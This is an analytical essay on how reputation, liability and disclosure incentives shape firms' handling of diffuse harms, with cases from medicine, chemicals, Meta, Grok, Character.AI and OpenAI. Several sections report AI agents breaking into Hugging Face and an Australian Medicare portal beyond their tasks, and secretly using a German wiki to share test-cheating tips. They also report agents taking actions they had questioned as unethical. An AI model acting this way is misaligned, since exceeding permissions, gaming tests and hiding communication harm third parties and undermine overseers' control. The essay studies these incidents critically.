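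The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool's help become less attentive when it is off.

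The rate was 28.4% before the tool arrived. Afterwards it was 25.3% with the tool switched on and 22.4% with it off, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Because a higher rate is better, a clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would conclude that the tool was helping.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every possible change. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the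 ones they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous kind. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advising caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed.

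Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would not help patients whose doctor normally uses AI but has to work without it for a day. The evidence is still thin, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Still, in a US survey reported in Scientific American's *Early results are in*, 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

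If the Polish drop is real and AI caused it, about six in every 100 patients left the clinic with an adenoma that their doctor would once have found, and nobody could tell which six. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each period to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so a patient could not notice the drop from a single colonoscopy. Any resulting cancer might take years to appear. The patient could then blame the doctor, the clinic or the company that made the tool, and the doctor may have used tools from several companies by then.

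### Misuse and downloadable models

Criminals who use AI usually need more than one tool. A fraudster might write messages with one company's model, clone a voice with another's and send everything through ordinary email. The victim will mostly blame the fraudster, and each company can argue that a rival's product would have worked just as well.

The formula for statistical illness applies here too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a fraudster's chance of success from 10% to 12%. Then k is 1.2, and one in six successful frauds would have failed without the model. Across a million frauds the harm could be large, but no victim could show that the fraud against them succeeded because of the model.

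Blame is even harder to assign when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer. The developer has no record of what they do with it and can't recall the copies.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records that tie a crime to an account. Those records help the company stop misuse, but they also help a court or a reporter prove that its model was involved. A company worried only about blame might therefore see an advantage in letting people download the model instead. The advantage is limited, because a downloadable model can still become notorious by name, and outside researchers can freely test it for dangerous abilities.

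### Blame that arrives in the end

Tobacco companies and opioid makers eventually paid many billions of dollars, and their reputations suffered badly. But a penalty deters a company only if it looks large enough when the company makes its decision, so delay and doubt can weaken deterrence even if the penalty eventually comes.

Researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by 1950, and the largest US tobacco settlement came in 1998. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 48 years is worth about one cent. OxyContin went on sale in 1996, and the largest opioid settlements came in the 2020s. A dollar due in 25 years is worth about nine cents at the same rate. A manager in either industry who foresaw the whole penalty could still have decided that selling was worth it.

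Late blame may also do little to stop a harm that is already under way. In the early 2000s, 3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, decided to phase out the chemical. DuPont faced lawsuits by then, but it began making PFOA itself. Much of its liability was for past pollution, and stopping would not have reduced that part.

Late blame can make other companies more careful. A chemical company that finds a persistent toxin in its neighbors' water today knows what happened to DuPont, and should expect a higher chance of getting caught and a larger bill. This works best when the new danger resembles the old one. AI developers have no such precedent for weakening doctors' skills, because no developer has yet paid anything for it.

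A company may adopt a new chemical even if it closely resembles one the company has just abandoned. DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013, shortly after the scientists' panel reported, and switched to GenX, a chemical from the same family. GenX is supposed to be less persistent, but scientists have not yet settled what its long-term effects on health are.

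## How protecting a reputation affects what a firm investigates and reveals

The public learned what DuPont knew about PFOA because lawsuits forced the company to hand over its files. Another company could conclude from this that it should pollute less or keep fewer files.

In the formula for a firm's cost, halving either the harm (H) or the chance that anyone notices it (n) halves the cost, but only halving the harm helps the public.

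Hiding a harm also weakens a company's financial incentive to reduce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product does $1 billion of harm, the chance that anyone notices is 20%, and the other three factors multiply to 0.25. The company's expected cost is $50 million. A safety measure that halves the harm for $20 million would save the company $25 million, so it is worth buying. But if the company first halves the chance of notice to 10%, the same measure saves only $12.5 million, so the company won't buy it and the public suffers an extra $500 million of harm.

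### Ways to keep a harm from becoming known

Protecting its reputation can lead a company not to study whether its product is harmful. Suppose the company above puts the chance of harm at 30% and would have to spend $80 million to make a harmful product safe. If it never investigates, its expected cost is 30% of $50 million, or $15 million. If it investigates and finds harm, a reporter or a court could obtain the study. Say this raises the chance of notice to 60%, so that carrying on would cost $150 million and the company would rather pay for the fix. The expected cost of investigating is therefore 30% of $80 million, or $24 million, plus the price of the study.

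This company would fix the product if it knew of the harm, but it has a financial reason not to find out. Society would gain an expected $276 million from the study, before subtracting the study's cost. If the fix cost less than $50 million, investigating would cost the company less than not investigating, excluding the price of the study.

A company that does investigate an incident can limit what the investigation covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited three researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, though it could have invited nobody. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. This left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure,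 which continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have to weigh how hard they can press.

A company can also try to keep research confidential by involving lawyers. US law generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice from disclosure in court. If a lawyer commissions a study to advise the company, the company can argue that this protection covers the results. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email isn't enough to secure it. Researchers may also ask fewer questions if they must clear each one with a lawyer.

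A company can also delay the news. A later loss matters less to the company today, but the delay may increase the harm, since people can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard about.

Finally, a company can restrict what its staff say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). In an open letter, the three denied mishandling information and wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

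The public doesn't know what the researchers shared. Some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. Even if the firings were justified, they could frighten other employees, because people who don't know exactly what they're allowed to share tend to share much less than they could.

All these steps can have innocent explanations. Studies cost money, an investigation needs some limits, and companies have real secrets. Any one step is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to hide harm.

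### Secondary risk management

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes primary from secondary risks, much as Rothstein and colleagues distinguish societal from institutional risks. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or damage to the auditor's reputation. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments were putting more of their effort into secondary risks.

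According to Power, organizations that fear blame may write more but make what they write less useful. Universities' references for students became so bland that employers hired consultants to check applicants instead. When Britain introduced new money-laundering rules, the press expected accountants and lawyers to flood the authorities with reports filed mainly to protect themselves. A company can report everything and still bury a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones.

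Power doesn't blame the individuals. A teacher who writes a frank reference takes a personal risk and gets nothing for it, so writing a bland one is sensible. But if everyone writes bland references, employers lose information they need. Power concludes that no organization has a reason to change first. He also doubts that gentler liability laws would help much, because defensive habits have become part of how organizations work.

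He objects to his own distinction. If a company's main asset is its brand, protecting its reputation is part of its primary business, and the two risks may be the same. This objection holds better for the company as a whole than for the people in it. A manager who hides a bad report may avoid blame and move to another job before the brand suffers. Evidence from share prices also suggests that when a company harms strangers, its loss can be far smaller than the public's.

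Power's lecture relies on examples, and he calls his own review of old accountancy magazines "impressionistic." The lecture explains how secondary risk management could make organizations less informative, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Instagram, has long employed researchers to study how its products affect people. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published some of their findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. On a 2019 slide, the researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

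Meta did not dispute that the slide was real. It replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them found Instagram helpful than harmful. These were fair points, and a survey of how teenagers feel also can't establish why they feel that way. But outside researchers could not weigh any of this until someone leaked the slides.

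The leak seems to have pushed the company both toward and away from investigating harm. The Journal reported in October 2021 that Facebook had slowed some product launches for "reputational reviews," in which staff considered how critics might attack a product and how it might affect children. In this case, fear of backlash led the company to look for harm. But an email that came out in 2026, in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, shows that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, asked colleagues after the leak whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple seemed to do little such research and drew less criticism. He did not order a change in the email, and Meta continued to do research.

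In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that lawyers had screened research on harm to children and sometimes blocked it. Sattizahn also alleged that a manager had ordered the deletion of a teenager's statement that adults had made sexual advances to his younger brother.

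Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. The number of studies is good evidence that Meta didn't stop investigating, but it doesn't answer the allegation that lawyers influenced the studies' questions.

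In a brief unsealed in November 2025, US school districts and other plaintiffs allege that Meta ended a 2020 study, Project Mercury, because it disliked the result. According to the brief, people in the study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, since people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit.

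That flaw is real, because people who give something up know they have and may expect to feel better. But it was foreseeable, so it matters whether Meta's researchers raised it before they saw the results. The brief quotes internal messages that favor the plaintiffs, so readers would need the full exchanges to judge them.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its products for children. Meta said it would appeal. The state relied partly on Meta's internal documents. If a rival had done the same harm without studying it, the state would have had fewer internal documents to use as evidence.

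### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The table tracks the news of the breach, using documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

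| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

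The Associated Press report *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Fortune, 2026) says Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. For up to 54 days of the nearly three-month wait, OpenAI apparently hadn't found the incident, which was later uncovered in a review of billions of its agents' runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days in the table, though OpenAI contributed to that delay by writing to an address meant for tips from the public.

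Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it is better to inform them even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

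Kwon's explanation is plausible, and a company set on hiding the breach could have said nothing. But a company reluctant to disclose would also say it wanted more facts. A warning that the portal was vulnerable would have helped Services Australia even before OpenAI had worked out everything its agent did.

### What OpenAI published and what outsiders found

OpenAI's email reached Australia only days after the company had suffered for keeping quiet about another incident. Its agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German wiki as a message board to exchange tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after independent researchers and Reuters made it public.

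According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation was about executives, not only lawyers. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents, and wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards."

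US congressman Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face hack. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, while no US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. The contrast suggests that the legal duty affected what OpenAI disclosed. The evidence is weaker because the Commission did not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI may have sent it after the news broke.

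OpenAI then became much more open. In September it published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

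Some of the details are unflattering. In two cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was allowed or ethical, then took it. In one of these, an automated grader did not consistently flag the behavior as a problem. A company that wanted only to look open could have left this out. The most recent incident was on October 6, so OpenAI must have published it within ten days. That is a large improvement on 83 days, though one case doesn't establish a trend.

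Readers can't tell from the 19 cases on the page how many incidents there were. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to misbehavior by its agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one incident can affect many organizations and the page may leave out minor incidents. Outsiders can't check what share of the serious incidents OpenAI has published.

Searching harder also makes a company look worse. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review records for possible incidents. At the same Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked." That may be good news about Anthropic's models, but a company that searched only a tenth of its records would expect to find about a tenth of its incidents, so the company that searched least could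 look better in a comparison of totals. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the number of agent runs searched and require both companies to search the same way.

### Warnings as evidence in court

Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation." A person suing a company for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is much easier if the company's chief executive has publicly predicted that kind of harm. A jury may also punish a company more severely for a danger it knew about.

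This gives a company an incentive to warn the public less, or to warn in terms too vague to quote. A rival that privately expects the same disasters but never mentions them leaves less evidence. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company." Fear of lawsuits could contribute to that, but so could a wish to sell shares.

The law also gives companies reasons to disclose dangers. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger, and a company that sells shares can be liable for failing to warn investors. Both duties favor people who do business with the company. A general warning to the public about catastrophic risk gives the company less legal protection, because a bystander hurt by an AI system never agreed to take the risk.

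### When it pays to disclose first

A company whose customers need to trust it has good reason to report its own failures. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know how often such agents exceed their instructions, and will prefer a supplier that tells it. If the supplier hides an incident and an outsider reveals it, customers will wonder what else it has hidden. After the wiki story, Mowshowitz gave OpenAI a "final warning" to reveal any other important incidents and called for mandatory disclosure (*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, 2026).

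Keeping quiet saves a company money only if

chance of exposure < cost of disclosing ÷ cost of being exposed

If disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million and being exposed would cost $200 million, hiding it has a lower expected cost when the chance of exposure is below 25%. But a company with many incidents has to consider them together. If it hides 100 and each has an independent 5% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. People will then stop taking the company's silence as evidence that there were no others. This may be part of why OpenAI, with thousands of employees and more than 100 affected organizations, decided to publish.

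Economists have shown that customers' suspicion can sometimes force companies to disclose. Suppose five suppliers had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year, and customers know that each supplier has counted its own. If all five stay silent, customers assume an average of two, so the suppliers with zero and one gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent ones average three, so the supplier with two publishes, and then the supplier with three. Customers can then infer that the remaining supplier had four.

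The argument fails if customers think a supplier may not have counted its incidents. A supplier that knows of four incidents can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never counted. Suppliers also have a reason not to count, since that is the easiest way to appear not to have done so. Voluntary disclosure therefore works best for harms that everyone knows the company measures, and worst for those it can plausibly claim never to have studied. It also works better for dangers to customers than for dangers to other people, because it is customers who reward disclosure.

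Better evidence could distinguish companies that disclose because they value openness, or expect to gain trust, from those that disclose only what is about to come out anyway. One test is whether a company reports incidents that outsiders were unlikely to find. On this test, the Medicare breach counts in OpenAI's favor, despite the delay, and the wiki counts against it. A second test is whether embarrassing incidents take longer to publish than harmless ones of similar complexity.

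The most direct test would be for independent auditors to search a random sample of a company's records. If they found 20 serious incidents and the company had already disclosed 15, it would have disclosed roughly 75% of such incidents. For research on harm, the equivalent would be a list of every study the company proposed, with the dates it approved, changed or stopped each one. Meta's account of Project Mercury would be much more convincing if its list showed that its researchers had objected to the method before the results came in. The plaintiffs' account would be much more convincing if the objections came only afterwards and Meta had accepted the same method in studies with welcome results.

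## What public backlash has cost AI companies so far

Three recent cases give some idea of how a backlash can hurt an AI company. xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, families blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for the deaths of teenagers, and Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over military uses that the company thought were dangerous.

None of these companies had publicly traded shares when its troubles began, so researchers can't use an event study to measure the reputational loss. They have only user numbers, legal reserves and a bankruptcy filing, and can't fully separate the effects of backlash from whatever else was affecting each business.

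### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results from its own public account. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

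The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the Grok images were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that about three million were sexualized, including images of men and children. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images in all. Sampling error could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low. The Center counted images of people in swimwear as sexualized, so the images in its total vary a lot in severity.

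Some of the victims were celebrities and others were ordinary users of X. Even those who used X were in much the same position as people who did not, because closing an account would not have protected them, just as it would not have protected the Ethiopian professor.

People noticed the harm almost immediately. The international press had the story by January 3 (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026), and governments around the world were objecting by January 6 (Chan, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, 2026). Grok's name was on every post, so the responsible company was easy to identify. In the formula for a firm's cost, n, a and d were therefore all fairly close to 1. The main unknown is r, the firm's loss per dollar of harm.

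Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, Canada, Brazil, Ireland and California opened investigations, and French prosecutors began a criminal investigation in May (Davies, *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, 2026). Three US senators urged Apple and Google to drop X and Grok from their app stores (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

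X responded within days with partial restrictions. On January 8 it limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users, and the following week it said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website. Musk said that month that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In April NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating sexualized images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

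### Grok's users during and after the scandal

Grok grew at the height of the scandal. The app-store ranks in the table come from Sherwood News. The market shares and quarterly figures come from Apptopia, a company that tracks app use, and Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported the market shares.

| Measure | Before | During or after |
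|---|---|---|
| Rank in Apple's app store | 44th (December 26) | 4th (January) |
| US market share | 14% (December) | 17.8% (January) |
| Growth in US downloads over the previous quarter | 13% (last quarter of 2025) | 29% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Growth in worldwide daily use over the previous quarter | 29% (last quarter of 2025) | 56% (first quarter of 2026) |

The scandal may not have caused this growth. An analyst told Reuters that the biggest reason was probably the promotion of Grok within X. But new users more than replaced any who left over the scandal.

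Grok downloads then fell by nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to figures cited by Social Media Today. Downloads peaked when the coverage was at its worst and fell after X restricted the image tool, which suggests the fall was a response to the restriction rather than a delayed punishment. Social Media Today also thinks the restriction reduced interest in Grok. If so, the company lost more business by limiting the harm than by causing it. Downloads count only new installations, so the fall doesn't show that existing users left.

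Large customers may have been warier than consumers. In their 2025 inventories, US federal agencies listed more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier, and only three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for OpenAI (Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*). Those inventories mostly predate the images, so they can't show a reaction to them. An earlier scandal in 2025, in which Grok produced antisemitic propaganda, may have deterred agencies, or they may have preferred other models.

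Of 260,000 Americans surveyed, 0.174% were paying for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Without a figure from before the scandal, this doesn't show whether paying users left.

### What Grok's images cost SpaceX

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* attributes this reserve only "in part" to complaints about sexualized images, though people often quote it as the cost of the Grok affair. Most of the images also appeared after December, which is another reason to doubt that the figure measures that cost. By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*,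 2026). A reserve can shrink because a company has paid some claims or because it now expects to pay less.

The company also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, "which has occurred in the past." This may refer to the wave of international bans and restrictions on Grok that Republic World mentions, but it may also refer to Brazil, which blocked X in 2024 after the company refused to obey a judge's order.

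The affair did not prevent a very successful stock-market debut. The February merger with SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion, but this is weak evidence because Musk ran both companies. The June debut is more independent evidence because outside investors bought the shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion, and its shares rose 19% on their first day. That rise took the company's value above $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026).

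The price also reflects the company's rocket and satellite internet businesses, so it could hide a large loss of value at xAI. But the known legal cost is small for a company of this size. The entire $530 million is less than 0.03% of $2 trillion, too little for an event study to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in the share price.

Other businesses still dealt with SpaceX. In May, Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. About 13 days of those payments would cover the original litigation reserve. The theory that companies lose reputation mainly with those they might harm predicts this, since Grok's images gave Anthropic no reason to expect worse data center service.

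Musk's own incentives also changed little. In March SpaceX replaced his xAI share award with about 302 million new shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, these depend on the company's market value and on building data centers off Earth, so another such scandal would matter to the award only if it affected either of those.

In March, French prosecutors said they had alerted US authorities that someone may have "deliberately generated" the deepfakes controversy to raise the value of X and xAI (eNCA, *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*). They have yet to prove this, but X's head of product did announce on January 6 that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. If a company expects to gain from outrage, r is negative, and a manager who watches only the company's own losses has no reason to prevent the harm.

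The final cost could still be much larger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes a European Commission investigation that was still open in December, 11 months after the images. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, but none of the three annual reports X has filed under it mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

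The affair has also affected other companies. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. Anger from non-users thus affected the industry mainly through governments, and far more slowly than users' reactions did through the app store.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI companions, was popular with children. Several families sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

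The harm was much harder to notice than the harm from Grok because the conversations were private. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that children chatted about violence, sexual assault and self-harm "without their parents' knowledge or supervision." A parent might not have seen those chats until after a child was hurt. Blame was also harder to establish, as in the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI.

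After families sued, the company made a larger change than X had. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November and introduce age checks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company described the change as at least partly a response to regulators' scrutiny. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, called the change "a very bold step."

Character.AI probably lost a limited number of users directly by banning chats for under-18s. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had said they were under 18 (*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*), so the ban affected at most about two million declared minors. The true number of children could be higher, because some lie about their age. Kentucky also complained that the ban was incomplete because children could still use other features,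 such as interactive stories.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). In July the company and Google settled with minors in Colorado, subject to the courts' approval (MLex, *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court*, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, which it blamed on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Character.AI, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

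Character.AI's accounts suggest that backlash was only part of the reason it filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media, a technology news site, found in a declaration by the current chief executive. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even if it had matched its record revenue every month and paid no legal costs, it would have lost at least $4.2 million a month.

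The same figures give a rough upper limit on the legal costs. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its spending on everything except computing and staff was therefore at most

$9 million + $5.3 million − $9.5 million = $4.8 million a month

Legal bills can have been only part of Character.ai's spending, which also had to cover marketing, rent and other expenses. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

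Advertisers didn't abandon Character.ai, whose monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Some growth was likely anyway, because the company had only started selling ads in its app in mid-2025. Many employees did leave, but the company said they doubted its long-term viability, which is different from being ashamed to work there.

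The lawsuits may have mattered most to potential investors. A company that loses $100 million a year needs continued investment, and few investors will provide it if an unknown share could go to plaintiffs. Backlash may therefore have determined when Character.AI failed, even if computing costs made failure likely. OpenAI faces at least 14 lawsuits over similar harms and has kept raising money, so the cost of such harms to a company appears to depend heavily on how strong it was beforehand.

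In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The company would have lost much of its value anyway because of its running costs, so most of that loss can't be a penalty for harming children.

### When refusing a use brings the backlash

Anthropic suffered a backlash for refusing to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security.

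Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

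Anthropic told investors that the dispute could bring "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. As Nolan reports, it warned that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even a bank or defense contractor that doesn't think Anthropic behaved badly may hesitate for fear that using Claude will cause trouble with its own government contracts.

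In Karpoff's example of the electroplating firm, customers don't mind the pollution because it doesn't hurt them. In Anthropic's case, the government was the customer, and it wanted uses, including surveillance, that Anthropic thought would hurt other people. The people who would be targeted may benefit from Anthropic's refusal, but most will never know it and have no way to reward the company, whereas the government could withdraw its business immediately.

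Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming more willing to use Grok. By May, months after the scandal over Grok's images, xAI had joined several other AI companies whose systems the US military had approved for classified use. In choosing a supplier, the Pentagon gave more weight to whether the company would allow military work than to the harm its consumer chatbot's images had done to strangers.

The immediate loss of federal business may have been modest. Anthropic appeared in 26 of the more than 400 uses in the 2025 federal inventories, or about 6%. This figure counts projects rather than dollars and covers only publicly identified uses, so including classified work could change the estimate.

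The refusal may also have won Anthropic customers who share its concerns. Social Media Today cites a Wall Street Journal report from the spring that businesses were increasingly interested in Claude, but better models would also explain that. A clearer test would be to ask new customers why they chose Claude, or to compare its growth among businesses that sell to the government with its growth among similar businesses that don't. Investors were evidently not put off for long, since Anthropic's share sale in November set a record.

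As with the banks' policies on guns and prisons, the size of the backlash can't show who is right. Someone who thinks a private company shouldn't decide which lawful weapons the military may use will see a fair response to an unreliable supplier, while someone who thinks mass surveillance is a grave harm will see a company punished for preventing it.

### Public opinion and people's behavior

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, which gave ChatGPT users who objected a reason to leave. A fall in ChatGPT's market share after the agreement wouldn't be enough to show that they did, because its share was already falling. According to Reuters' figures, its US share dropped from 80.9% in January 2025 to 52.9% in January 2026, an average of more than two percentage points a month, so only a faster decline would suggest a boycott.

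The same figures would be a poor way to detect people switching to Claude. The shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100% in both months, so the figures seem to leave out every other chatbot, and a user who moved from ChatGPT to Claude would disappear from them. A better study would count cancellations each day before and after the agreement and check how many of those users were back three months later, because users who cancel for a week cost a company very little.

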